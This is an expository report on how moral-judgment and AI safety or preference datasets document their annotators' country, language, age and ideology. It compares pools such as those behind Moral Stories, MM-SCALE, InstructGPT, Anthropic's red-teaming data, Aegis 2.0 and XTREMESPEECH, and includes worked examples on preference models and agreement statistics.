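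The definition of "reported" can matter more, most clearly for education, which isn't one of the four fields. Kunilovskaya and colleagues give a rate of 47.0% for recent tasks, compared with 13% for hate-speech datasets and about 10% for question-answering benchmarks. But 708 of the 894 tasks counted as reporting education had highly expert annotators, whose education the codebook automatically treats as reported. If those 708 were not counted as reported, the rate would be 9.8%. That is somewhat too low, since some authors do state their experts' degrees, but the rule probably accounts for most of the gap between recent tasks and the other two groups.

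The similar rates for country are partly a coincidence, because they measure different things. The 14.7% covers any clue to where annotators live, the 13% covers nationality and other information about location, and three of the four benchmark papers gave only a country of recruitment. The share of datasets that report the actual mix of countries in a pool is probably lower than any of these figures.

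The difference for age is probably due mainly to the choice of papers. Hate-speech researchers have much more reason to think about who finds a post offensive than a team writing trivia questions does. Several of the question-answering benchmarks also predate 2018, when the first data statement appeared. Wang and colleagues combine datasets from different years, so their 24% doesn't show what the makers of hate-speech datasets do now.

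Keywords affect the sample too, because authors who mention annotators in an abstract may describe them more carefully. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that this may make their rates too high. They compared their sample with 3,000 papers drawn at random from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 had annotation they could code. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, and neither sample had consistently higher rates. That gap hardly matters for recruitment, which authors describe for 90.4% of tasks, but it would be very large for a field with a rate of 7%.

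### Using the rates for moral datasets

None of these five studies is limited to moral datasets. The hate-speech survey is probably the closest match, because hate-speech annotators also judge conduct and often disagree. If moral datasets are similar, which is a guess, about a quarter of them include annotators' age and language, about one in eight includes something about country, and very few include ideology. The actual rates could be higher, since some makers of moral datasets come from psychology, where describing participants is routine, or lower, since many moral datasets take their judgments from online forums whose members never filled in a questionnaire.

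The rates are still useful for judging a single dataset. Most datasets don't report their annotators' politics, so leaving this out isn't a sign of unusual carelessness. But even though the omission is common, it still makes a model's agreement with "humans" hard to interpret.

The studies also count information about groups of annotators, usually from papers. They don't count how many dataset makers release annotator-level records.

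## What moral-judgment datasets publish about their annotators

Makers of moral datasets differ widely in how much they publish about their annotators, and newer datasets don't always come with more information than older ones. Five datasets from 2020 to 2026 show the range, but they are hand-picked and far too few to give a rate for the field.

The oldest dataset is Moral Stories, for which Emelin and colleagues had crowdworkers write a moral and an immoral action for each situation. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. For CADE, from *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), volunteers judged YouTube comments about celebrities facing public backlash. Graduate students labelled the moral themes of tweets in four languages for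 *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025). For *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers rated actions shown alongside pictures.

| Dataset and annotators | Country | Language | Age | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emelin and colleagues, Moral Stories: 130 contributors | Summary: 98.5% live in the US | Absent | Summary: age bands | Absent |
| Russo and colleagues, Moral Dilemma Dataset: forum commenters | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
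| Lo and colleagues, CADE: 57 volunteers | Summary: nationalities | Summary: first languages | Summary: generations | Absent |
| Trager and colleagues, MFTCXplain: 5 graduate students | Summary for two people, absent for three | Summary: native speakers | Summary: mean of 29 | Summary: leaned liberal |
| Park and colleagues, MM-SCALE: crowdworkers | Filter: US or UK | Filter: English-speaking | Absent | Absent |

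Each row covers the people whose judgments became the moral labels. The codes are based on the papers that introduced the datasets, and information in the released files could raise some of them.

Three of the five datasets publish a summary of their annotators' ages, two publish one for language, and one does for ideology. For country, two publish a full summary and a third publishes a partial one. With only five datasets, the order of age, country and language could easily be due to chance. The shortage of information about ideology probably isn't, because the much larger counts of language datasets show the same shortage.

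How much a dataset reports about its annotators depends little on its year of publication. Emelin and colleagues published their crowdworkers' ages and places of residence in 2020, while Park and colleagues reported only a recruitment filter in 2026. CADE and MFTCXplain, which report the most, recruited small groups and worked with them directly, which probably makes it easier to ask personal questions and get answers. But Emelin and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, as Park and colleagues did, so it is possible to describe crowdworkers too.

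### Labels taken from a forum

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum with over 22 million subscribers, users describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a verdict, usually NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"), and give their reasons. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. They kept the replies with one of those two verdicts and recoded the verdicts as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, or about 32 per dilemma.

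Posters supplied the dilemmas and commenters the judgments, but a language model rewrote and filtered the posts. Models train on a great deal of Reddit text and might have memorized a post and its verdict. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell every post without the forum's typical language. They then prompted the same model three times to classify whether each retelling came from r/AmITheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% that it never attributed to the forum.

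As a result, the commenters read the original post, with its tone and small details, while a tested model has to judge a retelling. If the retelling leaves out a remark that turned commenters against the poster, a model could disagree with the label for a good reason.

Nobody recruited the commenters, so a person's judgment enters the dataset only if that person uses Reddit, comes across the post and cares enough to reply. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours people who are online, expressive and comfortable sharing personal experiences in public. Their description of the forum's user base as demographically broad applies to its 22 million subscribers, not specifically to the people who wrote the 51,776 judgments. Even if each judgment came from a different person, there would be only about 0.2% as many annotators as subscribers.

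Collecting more comments wouldn't correct for who chooses to reply. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to refuse to lend money to a brother, and people who resent family obligations are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Three hundred replies would give a more precise estimate than 30, but they would still overrepresent those people.

Some commenters do mention their age and gender. Russo and colleagues used this limited subset to test whether demographic differences explain why models and commenters disagree. They estimated how common each age and gender was, drew a persona at random for each query, and told the model to answer as, for example, a 34-year-old woman who is active in discussions of moral dilemmas. They also inferred scores for every commenter's age, gender and partisanship from the subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) where that person had commented:

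score = Σ (comments in subreddit × subreddit's score) / Σ (comments in subreddit)

Each subreddit has a score from −1 to +1. For partisanship, −1 is the left and +1 is the right. Someone who wrote 30 comments in a subreddit that scores +0.5 and 10 in one that scores −0.1 would score (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.1) / 40, or 0.35, which is moderately right-wing. The score depends only on where someone comments, so a left-wing user who mostly argues in conservative subreddits would get a conservative score.

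The table still lists age and ideology as absent. The main text doesn't give the size of the subset, the ages in it or the distribution of the inferred scores. Russo and colleagues did not estimate country or language, and they removed usernames to protect the people involved.

Russo and colleagues compared the share of commenters who called an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. If 70% of commenters and 95% of the model's answers called it acceptable, the gap was 25 percentage points. The average gap was 27 and 29 points for the two kinds of persona, compared with 23 to 25 points for OpenAI's models without a persona.

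The personas didn't help, but this result only shows how well a model imitates, for example, a 34-year-old woman, not whether demographics explain the disagreement. To find out how women of that age on the forum judged the dilemmas, researchers would need judgments linked to the commenters' self-reported age and gender.

Russo and colleagues also used the commenters as a target for models. They extracted the values that commenters appealed to, such as autonomy and honesty, and calculated how often each came up for each topic. They then put values drawn from these distributions into the model's prompt. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for the best earlier method. They present this as a step towards "human-aligned moral guidance", but the humans are people who replied on one forum over six months. A developer who adopted the method would steer a model towards a group whose country,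 language, age and politics nobody has published.

Like the 2021 dataset SCRUPLES, the Moral Dilemma Dataset keeps the distribution of judgments, so readers can at least see how divided the forum was. Russo and colleagues note that earlier work on the forum usually gave each post a single verdict, either the majority's or that of the most upvoted comment. If the label depends on upvotes, the annotators also include everyone who voted without commenting, and even less is known about them.

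### A crowd known mainly by its filter

The MM-SCALE dataset has 8,444 computer-generated pictures and 21,977 short descriptions of actions that might take place in them. Three annotators normally rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable), and the label is the average of their ratings. In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and the annotators rated the action as neutral, though the description alone could sound dangerous.

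Park and colleagues recruited workers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had completed over 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95% and passed a qualification task. The recruitment section gives neither the number of workers nor the split between the two countries, so nearly all of them could have been American. The number of workers also determines how much each one could influence the dataset's roughly 66,000 ratings. If there were 60, each gave about 1,100 ratings on average, and a few people with unusual views could affect a large part of the dataset, whereas with 6,000 no individual would have much effect.

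In a footnote, Park and colleagues write that the annotators vary in age, gender, education, political orientation and regional background, and that they collect optional demographic information so that researchers can compare subgroups. The footnote gives no counts, percentages or ranges, so age and ideology still count as "absent" under the five-level scheme. The statement would be true of almost any large group of adults, including one that was 95% liberal. Neither trait counts as "available only on request", because Park and colleagues don't offer to share the answers. They could probably publish a summary without running another survey.

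The code for language is a judgment call because Park and colleagues describe the annotators as English-speaking and the pool as limited to English. That is closer to a requirement for taking part than to a description of anyone's first language.

Near its start, however, the paper defines alignment as agreement with its "US/UK English-speaking annotators, rather than universal moral correctness". This tells the reader whose judgments the labels represent, at least as far as the filter allows.

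The same limit applies to their human benchmark. They took pairs of actions for the same picture, held out one annotator's ratings, and checked whether that person ranked the two actions in the same order as the other two annotators. The rankings matched 71.8% of the time, while the tested models matched the human order in roughly 53% to 62% of pairs. But a person in Lagos or Seoul might also score below 71.8% against these workers' labels without being any worse at moral judgment.

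The annotation system also made limited use of a model. After an annotator rated an action, the system compared the rating with the model's prediction and required the annotator to confirm it if the two differed by at least one point. This happened for 5,284 actions, and annotators changed their rating for 366 of them. If the two ratings were close, the system asked the annotator to suggest another action for the same picture. Annotators therefore wrote some of the actions that they and others rated, so their backgrounds could have influenced both the ratings and which moral situations appear in the dataset.

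### Small groups and long questionnaires

Lo and colleagues needed to know about their annotators because they were studying whether people with different moral outlooks judge online shaming differently. They recruited 57 unpaid volunteers in Europe: 30 students of language technology, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. The volunteers watched a short news video about each of six celebrities, including J.K. Rowling and Andrew Tate, then rated YouTube comments about the celebrities from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). The dataset has 2,094 comments, with an average of 5.7 annotations each.

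An appendix lists nationalities for only 53 of the 57 volunteers: 38 Italians, two Spaniards, two Chinese people and one person from each of 11 other nationalities. It lists first languages for all 57, including 38 native Italian speakers.

The lists give "Iranian" and "Persian" as separate nationalities, and "Persian" and "Farsi" as separate first languages, although Farsi is the Persian name for the Persian language. Lo and colleagues seem to have copied people's own answers without merging them. This preserves what the volunteers said, but a reader who wants a count by country has to decide which answers to combine.

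None of the annotators gave English as a first language, even though all six celebrities are British or American and the comments appear to be in English, so some annotators may have missed slang or sarcasm. Lo and colleagues are also concerned that most of the annotators come from a different social background from the celebrities and know cancel culture more as spectators than as participants. The appendix describes the annotators, so readers can weigh both concerns.

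Lo and colleagues report age by generation: 36 members of Generation Z, 18 of Generation Y, two of Generation X and one baby boomer. They found no significant relationship between age and moral outlook, but only three annotators were older than Generation Y, so the data can't show much about older people. They left nationality out of the analysis because the pool was so unbalanced.

The volunteers completed a 30-item questionnaire on their moral outlook, based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Their answers were used to sort them into a group of 41 and a group of 16. The smaller group put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity.

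Psychologists have found that American conservatives tend to care more about these three concerns than American liberals do, but the link may be weaker or different among students and activists in Italy. Ideology counts as absent because the questionnaire measures moral concerns, and the answers don't establish that the 16 are conservatives.

Moral outlook, though, may be more useful than party politics for interpreting a moral dataset. In CADE, the two moral-outlook groups gave the same average unacceptability rating, 2.03, but their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. They also read some comments differently. The larger group thought 71% of the comments about Tate defended him, compared with 61% for the smaller group.

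Lo and colleagues also compared six small language models' answers with the majority vote in each group of annotators. The models' answers generally matched the students' votes better than the activists' or researchers'. But the students were the largest group, and a majority vote among more people tends to be less noisy, so the result may be weak evidence of whose morals the models reflect.

All of this information describes the annotator pool as a whole. According to a footnote, the dataset will be placed in a public repository, but the footnote doesn't specify whether its rows will link judgments to the annotators' traits. If they don't, other researchers won't be able to repeat the comparison by moral outlook.

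Trager and colleagues asked their annotators for even more information, but had only five annotators. The dataset has 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. For each tweet, annotators chose up to three moral categories, such as harm or loyalty, and highlighted the words that conveyed them. All five were graduate students, three women and two men. Two, from different parts of Brazil, labelled the Portuguese tweets, and each of the other languages had one annotator.

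Before annotating, the students completed a survey about their first and second languages, religion, household income, personality, moral outlook and political ideology. For ideology, they described their own position and filled in a questionnaire on social and economic conservatism. Trager and colleagues report that the group leaned liberal. They also describe the annotators as native speakers, but their description of the group doesn't give a country for the three who worked on English, Italian and Persian.

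This is the table's only summary of ideology, and because each language had one annotator, readers can't tell from it the ideology of the person who assigned a particular label. For example, a group of four liberals and one conservative would fit the description. If the conservative were the Persian speaker, every moral label on the Persian tweets would come from a conservative, even though the annotators leaned liberal overall.

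A single annotator gave each English, Italian and Persian tweet its moral label, and these tweets make up 64% of the dataset (1,933 tweets). Without a second label, agreement between annotators can't be calculated for these languages, so Trager and colleagues relied on regular discussions between annotators and researchers to check the work. The two Portuguese annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 in every category, but their scores had improved after they discussed their disagreements.

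Trager and colleagues tested two models released in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Both predicted the moral categories poorly, mostly with F1 scores below 0.35 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed labels and false alarms). The researchers conclude that current models have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. But in three of the four languages, the models were scored against the judgments of one graduate student. A low score there could mean that the model reasons badly about morality, or that it disagrees with that student in ways many other people would too.

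The comparison between cultures has the same weakness. Trager and colleagues found that hate speech in Portuguese and Persian more often involved violations of fairness, while hate speech in Italian and English put more emphasis on degradation, and they suggest that cultural context shapes these patterns. But different annotators labeled the Italian and Persian tweets, so the difference could also reflect how two people judge. It could also come from the subject matter, since the Italian tweets are mostly about politics and immigration.

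Trager and colleagues write that they include the annotator measures for other researchers to use. If the released files contain each student's answers, language and ideology, and probably age, would move up to "annotator-level record". Readers could then check whether the Persian speaker was the conservative. They still couldn't determine how ideology affects the labels, because five people differ in too many other ways.

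### Gaps passed from one dataset to the next

Dataset makers often reuse earlier material, and a good description of the new annotators may not cover the people who produced that material. *Social Chemistry 101*, which later datasets reused, took its 104,000 situations from four sources: 32,000 titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions, 30,000 titles from r/AmITheAsshole, 30,000 sentences from a collection of short stories, and 12,000 titles from the Dear Abby archives.

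Here the Reddit users supplied only the situations, while crowdworkers wrote and judged the rules of thumb. The crowdworkers were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. The paper describes its subject as the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, but this refers to the norms the researchers wanted to study, not to how they recruited workers or where the workers lived. The researchers collected some information about the workers, since the paper mentions that judgments varied with certain worker characteristics and discusses this in an appendix.

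Some of the labels depend heavily on whom the workers had in mind. For one question, workers guess how many people would probably agree with a rule. The makers note, for example, that kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting may be much more acceptable in some cultures than in others. Workers in Ohio and Montreal could therefore give very different answers and both be right about their neighbours.

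Most of the rules also have only one judge. The dataset has 365,000 sets of judgments for 292,000 rules. If every rule has at least one set, at most 73,000 rules can have more than one. At least about three-quarters of the rules would therefore have only one worker's judgments, so readers couldn't check whether other workers agreed.

Emelin and colleagues built Moral Stories on these rules, but their demographic summary doesn't cover the workers who wrote the rules. The French adaptation, Histoires Morales, reuses the English labels and has the same gap, so a reader who wants to know whose morality it represents has to trace its sources through three papers.

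Park and colleagues avoided part of this problem by collecting new ratings, so the labels come from their own annotators. But they took situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgments about everyday life, so they still depended on its contributors' choice of situations. If no contributor included a dispute over an arranged marriage, the new annotators would probably never rate one unless one of them suggested it.

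MFTCXplain mixes old and new labels. Trager and colleagues drew most of the tweets from existing hate-speech datasets. The English and Persian tweets were then relabelled under a stricter definition of hate speech, but the paper doesn't make clear who relabelled them. All 704 English tweets had originally been labelled as hateful, or as offensive and aimed at a group, but only 310 met the stricter definition. Of the 621 Italian tweets, 300 came from datasets that already used that definition, and these appear to have kept their original labels.

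Nearly half of the hate-speech labels seem to come from earlier annotators whom Trager and colleagues don't describe, so their description of the five graduate students doesn't cover everyone whose judgments are in the dataset. A coder should give the moral labels and the hate-speech labels separate rows and look up the original papers for the hate-speech labels.

Researchers choosing a dataset to reuse may not notice that information about its annotators is missing. Trager and colleagues compare four earlier datasets based on Moral Foundations Theory, including the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, with 35,108 tweets, and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, with 16,123 comments. Their table gives each dataset's language, size, platform, models and best score, but has no column for the annotators. Readers would have to check the original papers to find out who made the moral judgments.

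## What safety and preference datasets publish about their annotators

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues explain in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) that developers use the labels in safety and preference datasets as training data, as reward signals during training, and as a standard for evaluating models. A few contractors' views of what is cruel or indecent can therefore affect replies to users anywhere.

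### How a choice between two replies becomes a training signal

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so each worker applied their own idea of it.

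The researchers then trained a preference model on these choices. A preference model gives every reply a score, which here is higher for replies that the workers would find less harmful. Models of this kind commonly turn the difference between two scores into a prediction of how people will choose:

P(A judged less harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose 70% of people in country X judge reply A less harmful than reply B, but only 20% of people in country Y do. If 80% of the annotators live in X and the rest live in Y, they choose A 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The best-fitting difference between the replies' scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in A's favour. If 80% of the annotators live in Y instead, and opinion within each country stays the same, they choose A only 30% of the time. The difference becomes −0.85, so the preference model ranks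 B as the less harmful reply.

Anthropic's researchers used the scores to build safer assistants in two ways. In one, a model wrote 16 replies and the system kept the two with the best scores. In the other, reinforcement learning trained the model to write replies that scored well. The researchers also used the preference model to measure how harmless the assistants were. The crowdworkers' judgments therefore helped to train some of the assistants and to grade them. The harmlessness scores wouldn't show whether people elsewhere thought those assistants had become worse.

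An earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also relied on crowdworkers' common sense to define helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper describes this as good enough for testing a training technique, but not for deciding how a deployed model should behave. It suggests that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a preference dataset with input from a wider range of people.

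### Four annotator pools compared

The table applies the five-level scheme to four datasets. OpenAI's contractors compared outputs from InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Aegis 2.0 is an Nvidia dataset for training models that detect unsafe content. XTREMESPEECH contains hateful and otherwise extreme social media posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya.

| Dataset and annotators | Country | Language | Age | Ideology |
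|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: about 40 contractors | Summary: nationalities of 18 people | Not in the survey | Summary: age bands of 19 people | Not in the survey |
| Anthropic red-teaming data: 324 crowdworkers | Summary: all based in the US | Absent | Summary: age bands of 115 people | Absent |
| Aegis 2.0: about 12 annotators | Summary: all live in the US | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| XTREMESPEECH: 13 fact-checkers | Summary: number in each country | Summary: native speakers | Absent: "not recorded" | Absent |

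All four datasets have a published summary of their annotators' countries, a better record than that of the moral datasets, but none has one for ideology. The codes for InstructGPT come from its labeller survey, and released files could raise some of the other codes. Two of the age summaries cover only a minority of the annotators. The five-level scheme doesn't capture this, so a coder should write the number of people who answered next to the code.

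### The early labeller surveys

OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose values such feedback represents. OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

Judging by the published percentages, 18 of the 19 people gave their nationality. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and the other seven each came from a different country. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35.

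OpenAI's researchers write that their labellers came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only seven of the 18 were American or Filipino, and Bangladesh is in South Asia. The ethnicity question may explain the mistake. Ten people identified as Southeast Asian, although only four had a Southeast Asian nationality. Five were Bangladeshi or Indian, and some of them probably chose Southeast Asian because the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats that Southeast Asians were the largest ethnic group, and readers of either paper could easily think the pool had more Filipinos and Indonesians than it did.

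Non-response is a bigger problem. The nationalities of 22 of the 40 contractors are unknown, so the pool could have included as few as three Americans (8%) or as many as 25 (63%). Neither extreme is likely, but people who answer an optional survey may well differ from those who ignore it.

The selection process also shaped the pool in ways that a survey of age and nationality can't show. OpenAI's researchers write that they couldn't legally hire people on demographic criteria. They asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on which texts were sensitive. This cut-off favours people who already share the researchers' idea of what is sensitive, so 40 contractors from a dozen countries could still hold quite similar views.

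OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore follow both sets of instructions faithfully and prefer different replies. OpenAI also defined "harmless" for the final evaluations, with examples such as not denigrating members of certain groups. This makes its guidelines closer to the prescriptive kind, while Anthropic's are descriptive because they leave "harmful" undefined.

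OpenAI's labeller pools differed between projects, so a description of one is a poor guide to another. In the InstructGPT survey, only 17% of labellers were American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), published less than two years earlier, reported a similar survey of 21 labellers, who were more likely to be White and American.

An appendix to Anthropic's paper on helpful and harmless assistants describes roughly 30 selected workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk and includes a demographic survey. The red-teaming paper reports its survey in more detail. Of the 324 workers, 115 answered. None of the respondents was aged 18 to 24, and the largest age group, at 34%, was 35 to 44. About 82% were White, and 64% had a college or graduate degree. The survey also covered gender, sexual orientation and disability, but not politics.

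Even if all 324 workers had answered, the survey would describe the workers better than it describes their judgments, because about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 conversations. Those 50 averaged about 620 conversations each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. If most of these 50 workers were in their fifties, a preference model trained on the data would mainly reflect that age group, whatever the average age of the pool. The 115 respondents could include all of these 50 workers or none of them.

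The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't connect its answers to the conversations. They say this prevented them from studying how demographics affected the workers' attacks.

A second group, three reviewers hired through Upwork, later rated how successful the attempt to provoke the assistant had been in each of 1,000 conversations. Their ratings and the original worker's agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (another measure of agreement that allows for chance). These reviewers need their own row in any coding, since the survey covers only the people who held the conversations.

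*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a dialogue model, reports demographics separately for each pool of raters, including the 116 people who did the safety annotation, as far as privacy allows. Google's researchers found that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and acknowledged that the raters may not reflect the model's users.

Some datasets link judgments to the people who made them. DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, has annotator-level records, which let Oesterling and colleagues compare how demographic groups judge safety. PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, links the feedback of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their survey answers. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

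### Aegis 2.0 and its jury of models

Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples and 86,736 human annotations. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) attribute the annotations to a team of 12, but their ethics statement gives 12 as the average number of annotators at any given time over six months, so more than 12 people may have taken part. If there were exactly 12, each made about 7,200 annotations on average.

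In their ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues report that four annotators came from engineering and eight from creative writing, with specialities that include robotics, linguistics and photography. All lived in the United States. They add that the annotators' varied ethnic and religious backgrounds allow for representation across race, age and social status, but they give no figures. A dozen people can't statistically represent a country's races, ages and classes, and a reader can't tell whether any annotator was over 50, so age counts as absent.

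Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' personal views and cultural backgrounds may influence the labels, and that models trained on the data may reflect some cultural norms more than others. Without knowing the annotators' ages, languages or politics, it is hard to guess which ones.

The project leads' judgments also shaped the labels. The leads re-evaluated at least 15% of the work and sent corrections with explanations, and the team had group training every two weeks. Each conversation received at least three annotations, and annotators could mark it as safe, as needing caution, or as belonging to one or more hazard categories, such as violence or harassment. The annotators reached an agreement of about 74% while the leads were teaching them to apply one set of rules. If the leads had a particular view of, say, profanity, it would have spread through the team.

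The researchers then reduced the annotations to two labels, safe and unsafe, and counted "needs caution" as safe for the experiments in the paper. If two annotators think a dark joke needs caution and a third marks it as violence, the joke is labeled safe, although no annotator called it safe. A developer who wants a stricter filter can count "needs caution" as unsafe, and the joke would then be labeled unsafe.

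The annotators labelled whole conversations, so a refusal to help with a crime could be labelled unsafe because of the user's request. When the human vote was unsafe, three language models therefore judged the reply separately, and the majority decided its label. Ghosh and colleagues chose the models and their prompts by how well the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, an existing safety model trained largely on data generated by GPT-4.

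In one comparison, adding the jury's labels to a safety classifier's training data raised its F1 score on replies from WildGuard's benchmark from 0.511 to 0.753. The researchers had selected the jury to agree with WildGuard, so some of that gain is unsurprising, but the score on a different benchmark also rose, from 0.521 to 0.789. Saying that 12 Americans labelled Aegis 2.0 is incomplete, because the final label for many replies came from software whose behaviour depends on the judgments of other people, who are much harder to trace.

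Some samples had no human label. If every human-labelled sample had three annotations, 86,736 annotations could cover at most 28,912 samples, about 5,300 fewer than the dataset contains. The researchers' 5,200 model-generated refusals probably account for nearly all of the difference.

Aegis 2.0 also takes some prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore helped determine which situations Nvidia's annotators judged, much as Social Chemistry 101's writers influenced Moral Stories.

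The widely used safety datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix provide safe and unsafe labels without detailed annotation guidelines, according to Oesterling and colleagues. Even a full description of the annotators would therefore not tell a reader exactly what they were asked to judge. If two annotators disagree about a reply that mentions drugs, a reader can't tell whether they hold different values or understood the task differently. Oesterling and colleagues warn that a majority vote hides this distinction.

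### Why an audit should take one language at a time

A multilingual dataset can describe its annotators well overall but include almost nothing about those who worked on a particular language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) therefore audits language slices, the parts of a dataset in a single language. It covers 20 datasets and 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One slice comes from a study that only retested an existing dataset, so that study isn't counted among the 20.

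They argue that the parts of a single dataset often differ in size, origin and checking. One language may have texts by native speakers and several annotators, while another has machine translations that one person checked. An average over the whole dataset hides these differences. If a dataset has 9,000 items in French with an agreement of 0.8 and 1,000 in Hausa with an agreement of 0.2, the weighted average is 0.74, which looks acceptable despite the low agreement in Hausa.

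In UbuntuGuard, one of the audited datasets, the same procedure produced translations of unequal quality. Experts wrote the original questions in English, models generated policies and dialogues from them, and software translated these into African languages. For both Hausa and Swahili, one native speaker checked 20 sampled pairs. The Swahili policy texts scored 93.30 for translation quality, above the dataset makers' threshold of 70. The Hausa policy texts scored 66.37 and were released anyway. Onuoha and colleagues point out that the claim of expert authorship applies only to the English questions. A description of those experts would therefore not show readers whose judgment the Hausa text reflects.

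Onuoha and colleagues recorded 31 facts about each slice, including who annotated it, how many annotators there were and what background they had. They had no separate entries for age or political ideology, so their audit can't give reporting rates for the four fields. Only six of the 25 slices had a published figure for agreement between annotators in the slice's language. They didn't count figures for a whole collection or for agreement between a person and a model.

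Measuring agreement requires several people to read the same abusive posts, so some dataset makers have a good reason not to do it. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason but recommend that dataset makers state it. They also note that the languages with the fewest annotators may therefore get the least checking.

AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset, takes its Swahili tweets from three earlier collections, and a separate dataset on political hate speech merges the same three into 101,014 items. Different teams added different labels to these tweets, so each set of labels needs its own description of the annotators. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that comparing the labels could show how much a harm judgment depends on the categories annotators had to use. That would be difficult without information about the annotators, because the people changed along with the categories.

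An automated toxicity service, rather than human annotators, labeled the 25,000 French prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts. The people to describe are therefore those who labeled the service's training data.

In the audit, one person coded each slice, and Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the reliability of their coding, although they criticise datasets for the same omission. They found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, so they probably missed some. Their 20 datasets also include NaijaOffens, a Hausa resource that its makers announced but never released. The figure of six out of 25 is best read as a description of these slices and not as a rate for multilingual safety data.

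### Agreement in XTREMESPEECH

Onuoha and colleagues' clearest example of good documentation that misses a problem is XTREMESPEECH, a dataset that Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*. Maronikolakis and colleagues wanted annotators who knew the communities targeted by extreme speech, so they recruited independent fact-checkers in each country, interviewed them and involved them in designing the categories. The fact-checkers found 20,297 passages and labelled each one as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous.

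The dataset's full data statement lists the number of men and women in each country, describes the fact-checkers as native speakers of the local languages, and states that their ages were not recorded. But on the Kenyan passages, the annotators' agreement on the three labels was 0.13 (Cohen's kappa), the lowest figure in Onuoha and colleagues' audit.

Maronikolakis and colleagues published the figure themselves, in an appendix that gives separate results for all four countries. They call the Kenyan scores acceptable and the scores for Brazil and India low. Kenya comes last in the audit partly because the audit didn't cover Portuguese or Hindi.

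| Country | Annotators | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2 women, 1 man | 85.9% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Germany | 4 women | 68.2% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| India | 2 women, 2 men | 39.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Kenya | 2 men | 58.1% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Both versions of kappa use the same formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

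Cohen's kappa and free-marginal kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chose each label. In Brazil, more than 90% of the passages were derogatory, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 85% of the time. The annotators agreed 85.9% of the time, which is barely better than chance, so their kappa was 0.08. The free-marginal version assumes that random annotators would choose all three labels equally often and agree a third of the time. By that standard, the Brazilian annotators' agreement was very good.

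In their audit, Onuoha and colleagues contrast the Kenyan figure of 0.13 with 0.75 and 0.66 for two Hausa datasets, and suggest that annotators agree more when their own community designs the categories. But the Hausa figures are free-marginal, as they mention, and the Kenyan one isn't. Calculated the same way, the Kenyan figure is 0.37, so the gap is real but smaller than it looks.

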